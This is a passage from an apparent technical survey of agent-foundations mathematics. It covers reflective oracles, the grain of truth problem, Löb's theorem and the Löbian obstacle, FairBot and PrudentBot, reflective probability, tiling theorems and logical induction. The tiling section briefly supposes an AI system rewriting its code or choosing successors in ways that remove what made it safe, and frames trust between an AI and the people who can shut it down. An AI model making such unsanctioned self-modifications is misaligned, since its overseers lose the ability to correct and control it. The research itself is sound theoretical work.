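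Cantor's diagonal argument does not rule out this list, because the argument needs a rule that changes every probability, and programs with a reflective oracle can't compute one. Replacing each probability v with 1 − v, for example, leaves 1/2 unchanged. A rule that changes every probability must be discontinuous, and the programs can't compute the discontinuity because the oracle may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold.

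With this list, Lawvere's argument yields Brouwer's theorem. The post acknowledges that the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist already uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents discussed so far know one another's programs, but more often an agent has to learn what others do by watching them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this in 1993 for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the beliefs give some positive probability to the strategies the others really use, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

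The positive probability that each player assigns to the other's actual strategy is the "grain of truth", and it is difficult to guarantee. The players need beliefs over a class of strategies that also contains their best responses to those beliefs. A small class works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until some round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. For any belief about which of these strategies the opponent uses, some strategy in the class is a best response.

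*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that the grain of truth property fails when the class of strategies is enlarged to include tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A patient player who suspects the opponent of playing tit-for-tat may want to offer cooperation again after both have defected, which no strategy in the enlarged class would do. Adding this response to the class changes the players' beliefs, and therefore their best responses, again. The class of all computable strategies also fails, because a player usually needs more computing power than the strategies it is learning about. A solution has to be a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about itself, which makes it a fixed point of this enlargement.

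Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle. It contains its own best responses for these reasons:

1. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that do not halt, so every program defines a strategy, and a player can go through all of them without having to know which ones halt.
2. A weighted mixture of all these strategies, which represents a player's beliefs, can itself be carried out with the oracle.
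3. Against such a mixture, a player can find the best action by comparing expected utilities with the oracle, as in matching pennies.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) give a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say the 2016 paper did not give the proof in full. If all players know their own payoffs, see one another's actions and play best responses, their behaviour almost surely comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Impatient players of repeated matching pennies would end up choosing heads about half the time, even though their reasoning does not require them to randomise.

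### How the proof avoids earlier impossibility results

John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four conditions together in games such as matching pennies. First, players must be able to learn to predict each other. Second, a simple change to a strategy in the class, such as renaming the actions, must give another strategy in the class. Third, the class must contain approximate best responses. Fourth, for every random strategy in the class, the class must also contain a deterministic one that takes only actions that the random one takes with at least some fixed probability.

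The oracle class fails the fourth condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the action of program number t and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and in the round with that number it takes an action that the strategy of Wyeth and colleagues never takes in that round.

A result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young is harder to answer. If a small random real number is added to each payoff in matching pennies, a player's two actions almost never have exactly the same value. The players then have no reason to randomise, and a deterministic player who can be predicted will lose. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem allows only a countable set of games, which excludes arbitrary real payoffs. They add that the oracle can adjust the probabilities of non-halting programs so that the two actions have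 exactly equal value. The players can therefore be indifferent because of how the oracle fills gaps in their beliefs, rather than because of anything they have observed.

### When the players do not know the game

Players that choose best responses may never reach equilibrium if they also have to learn the rules. In an example from Leike and colleagues, neither player knows that the game is matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the second always plays heads and wins the rest. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But each strongly believed from the start that departing from its own routine would lead to zero reward forever, so neither tests this belief.

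The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis about the world at random, according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. If all players do this in any computable game, then for every ε above 0, the probability that any given player is within ε of a best response tends to 1 over time.

The theorem's standard for each player covers only the future that is still open. An agent whose exploration has caused irreparable damage can therefore meet the standard by choosing the best of its remaining options. Players also need not learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their behaviour there may be far from a best response.

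### Approximation without a known error

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a second, deterministic program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about itself, and then do the opposite. The oracle would have to answer yes or no because the second program is deterministic, and either answer would be false.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses for each of the oracle's answers that converges to the right one, but nobody can in general tell how close the current guess is. Whether a program halts is also limit-computable, because one can run the program and guess "no" until it stops and "yes" afterwards. The guess is eventually right, but a "no" after a million steps may still be wrong.

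To approximate the oracle, an algorithm takes the first k questions from a list of all questions and gives each a probability of yes that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in these questions for k steps to check for contradictions, then moves on to k + 1. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it changes earlier ones. It revises each answer only finitely often, but an answer that has stayed the same for a long time may still change.

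The strategies in the convergence theorem for Thompson sampling are also limit-computable, so the theorem applies to the limits of computable approximations. It does not guarantee anything about the predictions or play of an agent that stops computing after a fixed time.

### Many oracles, and the need to share one

Suppose two programs each output 1 if, according to the oracle, the other is more likely than not to output 1, and output 0 otherwise. Both may output 0, both may output 1, or both may output 1 with probability 1/2. Each case corresponds to a different reflective oracle, and the definition does not determine which one to use.

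If the two programs consulted different oracles, one could output 1 and the other 0, and both predictions would be wrong. The agents therefore have to share an oracle, and it determines in advance which possible outcome they will expect. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

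Agents that share a reflective oracle can still reach a bad outcome. Suppose two of the maximisers that Fallenstein and colleagues describe play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both defect under every reflective oracle, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

### Cooperative oracles

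Other programs allow more fixed points. Suppose each player's program copies the other's probability of cooperating. Every probability p from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2p. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed selecting the reflective oracle under which both players cooperate for certain. More generally, the selected outcome should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other fixed point would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

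This condition excludes nothing if it applies to all programs. For every program with some utility function, there is another with the opposite one, so any change makes some program worse off. Garrabrant therefore counts only the programs that a computation depends on, directly or through other programs. A third program that has higher utility when the two players defect is not counted, because neither player queries the oracle about it. Garrabrant defines dependence by which programs a program queries, and concedes that this definition is clumsy.

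A cooperative oracle chooses only among the fixed points that the programs allow. If one player matches the other's probability of cooperating, but the other always cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower, the only fixed point is mutual defection. Cooperation therefore still depends on who wrote the programs and why. (The next section describes programs that cooperate after proving something about each other.)

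Garrabrant also hoped to use these oracles for bargaining between players who disagree about what is fair. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $100, and the other thinks an equal split is fair. If the proposer offers $40, the other player can accept with probability 5/6. The proposer then expects 5/6 of $60, or $50, which is no more than an equal split would give. Each player needs its own idea of fairness, and Garrabrant left open how to choose one.

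Garrabrant later stopped working on the idea, and others continued it in forum posts. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for games with any number of players and moves that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium like one a cooperative oracle would select. The first existence proof for cooperative oracles dealt with the players' strategies, whereas the proof for reflective oracles deals with candidate oracles. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* reports that the cooperative proof can be carried over to candidate oracles.

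### Agents that predict themselves

An agent may also be uncertain about its own future behaviour. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, as a variant of Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the best course of action. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of planning them, as if it were predicting another agent, and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction. Developers build some practical systems in a similar way, by training a model to imitate the results of a compute-intensive search so that the system needs to search less.

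Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's actual strategy is among those it considers possible for itself, but did not show that any class of strategies makes this true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the reflective-oracle class does. This use of the oracle is easier to defend, because a single agent can reasonably use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. The 2023 convergence argument also requires a technical condition that no one has proved for any class.

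Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend self-prediction to many agents. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, so an agent's own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice. It therefore compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. (A later section discusses whether this way of choosing is rational.)

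A universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents, because the same code can describe several of them. An agent whose prior favours simple universes therefore starts with some expectation that other agents resemble it.

If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This equilibrium allows cooperation that Nash equilibrium rules out, but its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may be wrong.

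To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues prove the existence of a new kind of oracle called the reflective universal inductor. A program can query it about whether a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind that use the same oracle gives the next bit of a sequence a probability greater than p of being 1. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not distribute the missing probability of programs that never halt, so it avoids the arbitrary adjustments that help players reach equilibrium in Wyeth and colleagues' work.

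However, all agents that use it must share the same prior and oracle. They can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, because the existence proof limits how many questions a program may ask before each output. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior determines a single inductor, so the problem of selecting one may remain.

These agents have been proposed as a theoretical model for AI systems built on language models, which also predict their own actions and what they will observe next. The comparison fits how such systems make predictions. But the proof that the agents come to predict one another relies on an oracle that ranges over every program, and a trained model with a limited range of hypotheses may assign zero probability to what the other agents actually do.

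## Self-reference and trust in one's own reasoning

An agent that predicts its own later actions, as Self-AIXI does, must also decide whether to rely on them. This matters in practice if an AI system can rewrite its code or design a successor. If a system examines how it reasons and would rather reason differently, it has a motive to change itself, and the change may remove whatever made it safe. An agent is reflectively consistent if, when it examines how it reasons and decides, it endorses that method and so doesn't want to replace it.

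*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) includes reasoning about oneself among the obstacles that embedded agents face. Reflective consistency is also called tiling. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it, so that it repeats from one version of the agent to the next like a pattern on a tiled floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust similarly, saying that one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two agents may be the same AI system at different times, or an AI system and the people who can shut it down.

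The first work on tiling used formal logic, because logicians already had well-developed tools for self-reference.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for the arithmetical sentence "S proves P". Anyone who trusts S to prove only true sentences accepts □P → P for every sentence P. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that S itself proves □P → P only if S also proves P.

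The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If S proves P, then S proves □P, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that S can reproduce.
- S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). In other words, S can prove that its theorems include whatever follows from them in one step.
- S proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact stated inside S.

Now suppose that S proves □P → P.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if S proves L, then P".
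2. If S proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent, and by the third fact it proves □L. From these it can prove P. S can carry out this argument itself, so S proves □L → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P, S proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
5. By the first fact, S proves □L.
6. From steps 3 and 5, S proves P.

The argument does not depend on whether P is true. If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that S is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

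Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence H that is equivalent to □H, the statement that H is provable in S. Because of this equivalence, S proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. This rules out the possibility, which the equivalence alone might seem to allow, that H is false and unprovable.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what the theorem means for an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose the agent takes an action only if S proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that would follow the same rule with the same S, and it would like to argue as follows:

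1. The successor will take an action b only if S proves "b is safe".
2. If S proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

A person who trusts S would accept this argument, but the agent needs a proof in S. Step 2 has the form □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, S proves it for a particular action only if S already proves the action safe. If S proved step 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

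An agent usually builds a successor to work out things the agent cannot, so it may be unable to prove in advance that each action the successor might take is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do, and called this the Vingean principle.

Another option is to give the successor a weaker system. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 can prove that if PA proves a program will never produce some forbidden output, then the program never will. If the program did produce it, PA could prove that too, by tracing the program's steps, and so would be inconsistent. An agent that uses PA+3 can therefore approve a successor that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic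 Logic* calls this loss of mathematical strength at each step the undesirable part.

If trusting an AI means formally proving that its conclusions will be true, the same limit applies to its designers. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that they can then trust only a system whose reasoning is strictly weaker than their own. Adding the axiom "whatever S proves is true" to a formal system S does not help, because Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger system that results.

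### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

Löb's theorem has a more welcome consequence in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The players are again programs that can read each other's code, and the payoffs are the same as in the last section.

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz returned to the idea in 2004 and called such a pair a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

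Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each seems to be waiting for the other to move first and one might expect both to search for a proof, fail, and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, given no hints, all got the outcome wrong at first.

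Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that the two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. It follows that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
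4. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program's search finds such a proof, and both cooperate. The agent in the previous example could not approve its successor because it had no proof of □P → P. For the FairBots, □P → P is provable because each is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates.

The argument also works when the two FairBots are different programs. They can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share a part strong enough for the argument.

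*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation and assumes that the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, to conclude that both programs cooperate. The assumption is unnecessary here, because the programs cooperate once they find the proof, even if the system is unsound. FairBot does need soundness to avoid exploitation, because in an unsound system it might find a proof that a defector will cooperate, and then cooperate with it.

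### Why there is only one outcome

In the earlier example of two programs that copy each other's probability of cooperating, every probability was a fixed point, but FairBots have only one. Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic about equations of the form p ↔ φ(p), where p is a sentence. If p appears on the right only inside a □, the equation has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

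One can also calculate the solution one level at a time. At level 0, every sentence of the form □X counts as true. At each higher level, □X counts as true if X is true at all lower levels. The values eventually stop changing, and for programs like FairBot the final values give the moves they actually make. Each value depends only on lower levels, so the calculation has only one possible result.

FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

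The second check has to use PA+1, which is PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because PA doesn't prove the false claim that the defector cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove. In the level-by-level calculation, "PA+1 proves X" excludes level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent.

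| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against a constant defector | PrudentBot against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 and above | cooperates | defects | defects |

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also stress how artificial the setting is, since the players exchange source code with perfect reliability. They describe their theorems as showing that a better decision theory is possible, and make no claim that it is practical.

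### Limited searches and a shorter proof

FairBot as defined so far may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, examines proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none that its opponent will cooperate. Write □ₙP for "S proves P in at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch proves a bounded form of Löb's theorem: if S proves

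□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k,

and f grows fast enough, then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate has to include k, but k takes only about log k characters to write in binary. For large k the proof is therefore shorter than the search limit, and both programs find it. Critch extends this to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, provided each searches long enough when its opponent's code is long.

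The theorem holds for all sufficiently large k but does not give a practical value. Critch's example of a very large limit is 10¹⁰⁰ characters, and the time needed to check every possible proof grows exponentially with the limit.

Demski hopes to base this kind of cooperation on a different result, Payor's lemma, as a reply under *Seeking Collaborators* explains. The lemma states that if S proves □(□P → P) → P, then S proves P. Its proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor the third fact about provability:

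1. P trivially implies □P → P, so □P implies □(□P → P).
2. By assumption, □(□P → P) implies P, so S proves □P → P.
3. By the first fact, S proves □(□P → P).
4. By the assumption again, S proves P.

To use the lemma, let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove □P → P, that is, if S proves that both programs cooperate, then they do. If S proves this, both programs cooperate, so the assumption of the lemma holds.

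### A probability for every sentence

A formal system might state its trust in itself more directly if it could define truth for its own sentences. Alfred Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth predicate, because the diagonal lemma would then produce a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that it is untrue.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. MIRI, in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Let Pr be a function that gives every sentence a probability, and let the language contain a symbol Pr′ that refers to this function. The reflection principle requires, for every sentence X and all rational numbers a and b:

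if a < Pr(X) < b, then Pr(a < Pr′(X) < b) = 1.

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence W, "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". In the notation above, W is equivalent to Pr′(W) < 0.3.

- If Pr(W) were below 0.3, the reflection principle would make it certain that Pr′(W) < 0.3. This is W itself, so Pr(W) would be 1.
- If Pr(W) were above 0.3, W would be certainly false, so Pr(W) would be 0.
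- The only remaining possibility is Pr(W) = 0.3.

The function then assigns probability 1 to Pr′(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower range around 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to the value being just below 0.3, and 0.7 to the value being 0.3 or just above.

The closest analogue of the liar sentence is a sentence G that is equivalent to Pr′(G) < 1. If Pr(G) were below 1, G would have probability 1, which is a contradiction, so Pr(G) must be 1. The function therefore assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr′(G) is less than 1, although the true value is exactly 1. It also assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr′(G) is above any given rational number below 1, so its error is infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive real number. In a comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the researchers compared this limitation to computer arithmetic,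 where programmers avoid relying on exact equality between decimals.

### How Kakutani's theorem supplies the function

The existence proof again uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. A function is coherent if it follows the laws of probability and assigns probability 0 to every contradiction and probability 1 to every axiom. For each coherent function Q, let F(Q) be the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "Q(X) lies strictly between a and b", with the symbol Pr′ written in place of Q.

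- The coherent functions form a compact convex set.
- F(Q) is not empty. The axioms do not mention Pr′, so one can interpret the symbol as Q without contradicting them.
- F(Q) is convex, because a mixture of two functions that are both certain of a statement is also certain of it.
- F has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of functions Qₙ converges to Q, and Q(X) lies strictly between a and b. From some point on, Qₙ(X) does too, so every function in F(Qₙ) is certain of the corresponding statement. Any limit of such functions is also certain of it.

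Some function Pr therefore belongs to F(Pr), which means that it satisfies the reflection principle.

The closed graph depends on the strict inequalities. If a sequence of probabilities approaches 0.3 from below, "less than 0.3" is true of every member but false of the limit. An exact principle would fail at the limit, just as the traffic service has no accurate announcement if all the drivers switch at one half. Splitting the probability of W between the two sides of 0.3 is like the indifferent drivers dividing between the two routes.

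*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It gives some sentences about their own probability a range instead of an exact value, and that range can be as wide as 0 to 1.

### What the function does not provide

To overcome the Löbian obstacle, an agent would need to know that the reflection principle holds for its own probabilities. But although Pr satisfies the principle, it does not assign probability 1 to the statement that it does.

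1. Since Pr(G) = 1, it is certain that Pr′(G) < 1.
2. By the principle, which it now applies to itself, it is certain that Pr′ gives the sentence "Pr′(G) < 1" probability 1.
3. That sentence is equivalent to G, so it is certain that Pr′(G) = 1.

Pr would then assign probability 1 to a contradiction, which no coherent function can do. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that Pr cannot assign any positive probability to its own coherence together with an internal version of the principle. Researchers had hoped for a positive probability because the agent could then have conditioned on the principle to gain more trust in itself. A weaker internal principle may still be possible.

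Satisfying the reflection principle does not guarantee good decisions either. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post considers a sentence built like W but with a threshold of 0.1, so that its probability is 0.1. The agent chooses between a certain $5 and a bet that pays $10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The bet is worth $9 on average, but the commenter describes a function that appears to satisfy all the requirements and still leads the agent to take the $5. Under this function the agent is certain that it will take the $5, so the principle does not restrict what it expects would happen if it took the bet. It may expect that the sentence would then be true with probability above one half, which would make the bet look worth less than $5.

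Yudkowsky acknowledged that the result did not yet solve the problem of self-modification. The proof gives no way to compute the function, and nobody had worked through an example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### Trained networks are not proof systems

Löb's theorem applies to a system whose theorems include everything that follows from them, and which can prove this about itself. A trained network has no fixed set of theorems. It may accept P and P → Q but reject Q, or give a different answer when someone rewords the question, and then the proof of Löb's theorem fails at its second step. The argument for FairBot also starts from provable facts about each program's code, and nobody knows how to prove comparable facts about how a large network will respond to a proof.

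Trust does not always need a proof. People make plans that depend on their own later judgement, and engineers routinely use software to prove facts about other programs. But these program analysers avoid the obstacle because each handles a limited range of questions and none has to establish its own soundness. People's confidence in themselves is fallible, and small risks add up if a system changes itself many times. A system that makes a billion independent changes has a 99% chance of making no harmful one only if the risk from each is at most about 1 in 100 billion. Ordinary judgement is not that reliable, which is why some researchers turned to proof.

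The obstacle matters most for designs in which an AI must prove that a new version of itself is safe before adopting it. Developers could avoid it by keeping part of the system fixed, which the system would then never have to justify to itself. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader proposed this for systems whose learning algorithm stays the same while what they learn becomes very powerful. Demski replied that if developers do not know what algorithm training has produced, they cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. Those agents would still have to decide which successors to trust, even if the outer procedure were fixed.

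### Tiling without proofs

Demski has lost interest in the logical approach and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof for every action. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this observation to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility.

The agents that Demski and colleagues describe follow updateless decision theory, which means they act as they would have wanted to commit to acting before making any observations. The simpler version of the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. If a policy includes a self-modification that changes some later response, another policy can produce the same outward behaviour by choosing the new response from the beginning. Demski and colleagues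 assume that only outward behaviour affects utility, so the two policies are equally good and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This agent makes all its decisions at once, so it has no later decisions to trust. A more realistic agent chooses each response when it needs it, but then its choices may not be coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice will be red with probability q, then red is worth 5q dollars and green is worth 10(1 − q). Red looks better whenever q is above 2/3, even though green both times would pay twice as much as red both times. An agent in this position would have a reason to rewrite its other response.

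The most developed theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that there are no such traps and that each self-modification changes only one response. The agent need not know its later action, only that it will come from the same decision rule, which satisfies the Vingean principle. But the agent must also expect the later choice to be worth at least as much as the best combination of actions it can now evaluate. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider the assumption too strong.

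A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. It shows that the error carries over unchanged, so the agent may prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. To remove the incentive entirely, the error would have to shrink to zero uniformly across all available self-modifications as the agent learns. The note does not prove that a learning agent would achieve this.

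These theorems also require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The probability function from 2013 could represent them, but it is uncomputable. Demski and colleagues therefore look to logical inductors, which are computable and develop accurate beliefs about their own beliefs.

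## Logical induction

People often hold sensible degrees of confidence in mathematical claims they can neither prove nor refute, but the laws of probability do not allow this. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit might give φ a probability of 10%. But if φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the laws require a claim to be at least as probable as anything it follows from. So φ must be as certain as the axioms. If φ is false, its probability must be 0 for the same reason, so a reasoner who obeys these laws exactly must already know every digit of π.

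A program's output is also a matter of logic, so an agent that tries to predict its own future conclusions faces the same problem. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace awareness of the problem to at least I. J. Good in 1950. They propose a standard for good reasoning about unproved sentences and an algorithm that meets it.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

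A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone whose betting odds break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power.

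"Logical Induction" describes a market in which a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell at that price. These prices are its probabilities. A slow deductive process also publishes theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves in at most n characters.

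A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A strategy maps the prices so far, including that day's, to the number of shares to buy or sell. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every plausible world, because the truth of many sentences is not yet known. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

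Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Until the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader might lose everything it has paid. After that, each share brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so the trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process has published "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

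### The firm, the budgeter and the market maker

The algorithm simulates a market. It includes every efficient trader by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and numbering the pairs. If a program does not produce a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. The trader for pair k joins on day k, so the algorithm runs only finitely many programs each day.

Some of these traders would take unlimited risks. A subroutine called the budgeter prevents this by scaling down any trade that could, in some plausible world, lose more than the trader has left. For example, if a trader with a budget of $1 has lost 70 cents and proposes a trade that could lose another 60, the budgeter halves the trade. It doesn't change the trades of traders that never come near their limit.

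Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs to cover its losses. The trading firm therefore runs one copy of each trader k for every whole-dollar budget b, multiplies each copy's trades by 2^(−k−b), and adds up the results. With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total.

The market maker receives the firm's combined strategy and has to choose prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Let V be a list of prices for the sentences that the firm might trade, and let T(V, φ) be the number of shares of φ that it buys at those prices, counting sales as negative. The market maker uses the function

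fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V, φ))).

The function fix raises the price of whatever the firm buys, lowers the price of whatever it sells, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the argument uses only the function's fixed points. The possible price lists form a cube, and fix is continuous if the firm's trades vary continuously with prices. By Brouwer's theorem, fix then leaves at least one price list unchanged.

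At such a fixed point, if the firm buys any shares of φ, the price of φ must be 1, since otherwise fix would raise it. If the firm sells shares of φ, the price must be 0. The firm's trades therefore make no profit in any world, because it only buys shares for $1 that are worth at most $1, or gives shares away.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational prices, which the algorithm cannot output. But because gains vary continuously with prices, there are rational prices nearby at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The market maker searches through all rational price lists until it finds a suitable one. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth values of the sentences being traded affect the gains. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1.

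The firm's gains are always below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. If a trader did, one of its budgeted copies would too, and that copy's gains would still be unlimited after multiplication by its fixed weight. The other copies lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited.

### One sentence and one trader

Suppose the firm trades a single sentence and buys 2(0.6 − p) shares when the price is p. It buys below 0.6, sells above 0.6, and trades more the further the price is from 0.6. The price adjustment becomes

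fix(p) = max(0, min(1, 1.2 − p)),

and its only fixed point is 0.6, where the firm does not trade.

Repeating the adjustment does not lead to this price. At 0.2 the firm buys 0.8 shares, which raises the price to 1. At 1 it sells 0.8 shares, which returns the price to 0.2, and the two prices alternate forever. Adding half the number of shares bought to the price would reach 0.6 in one step, but the prices would alternate again if the firm bought 4(0.6 − p) shares. A step size that works for one strategy can fail for another, and the firm's strategy changes daily.

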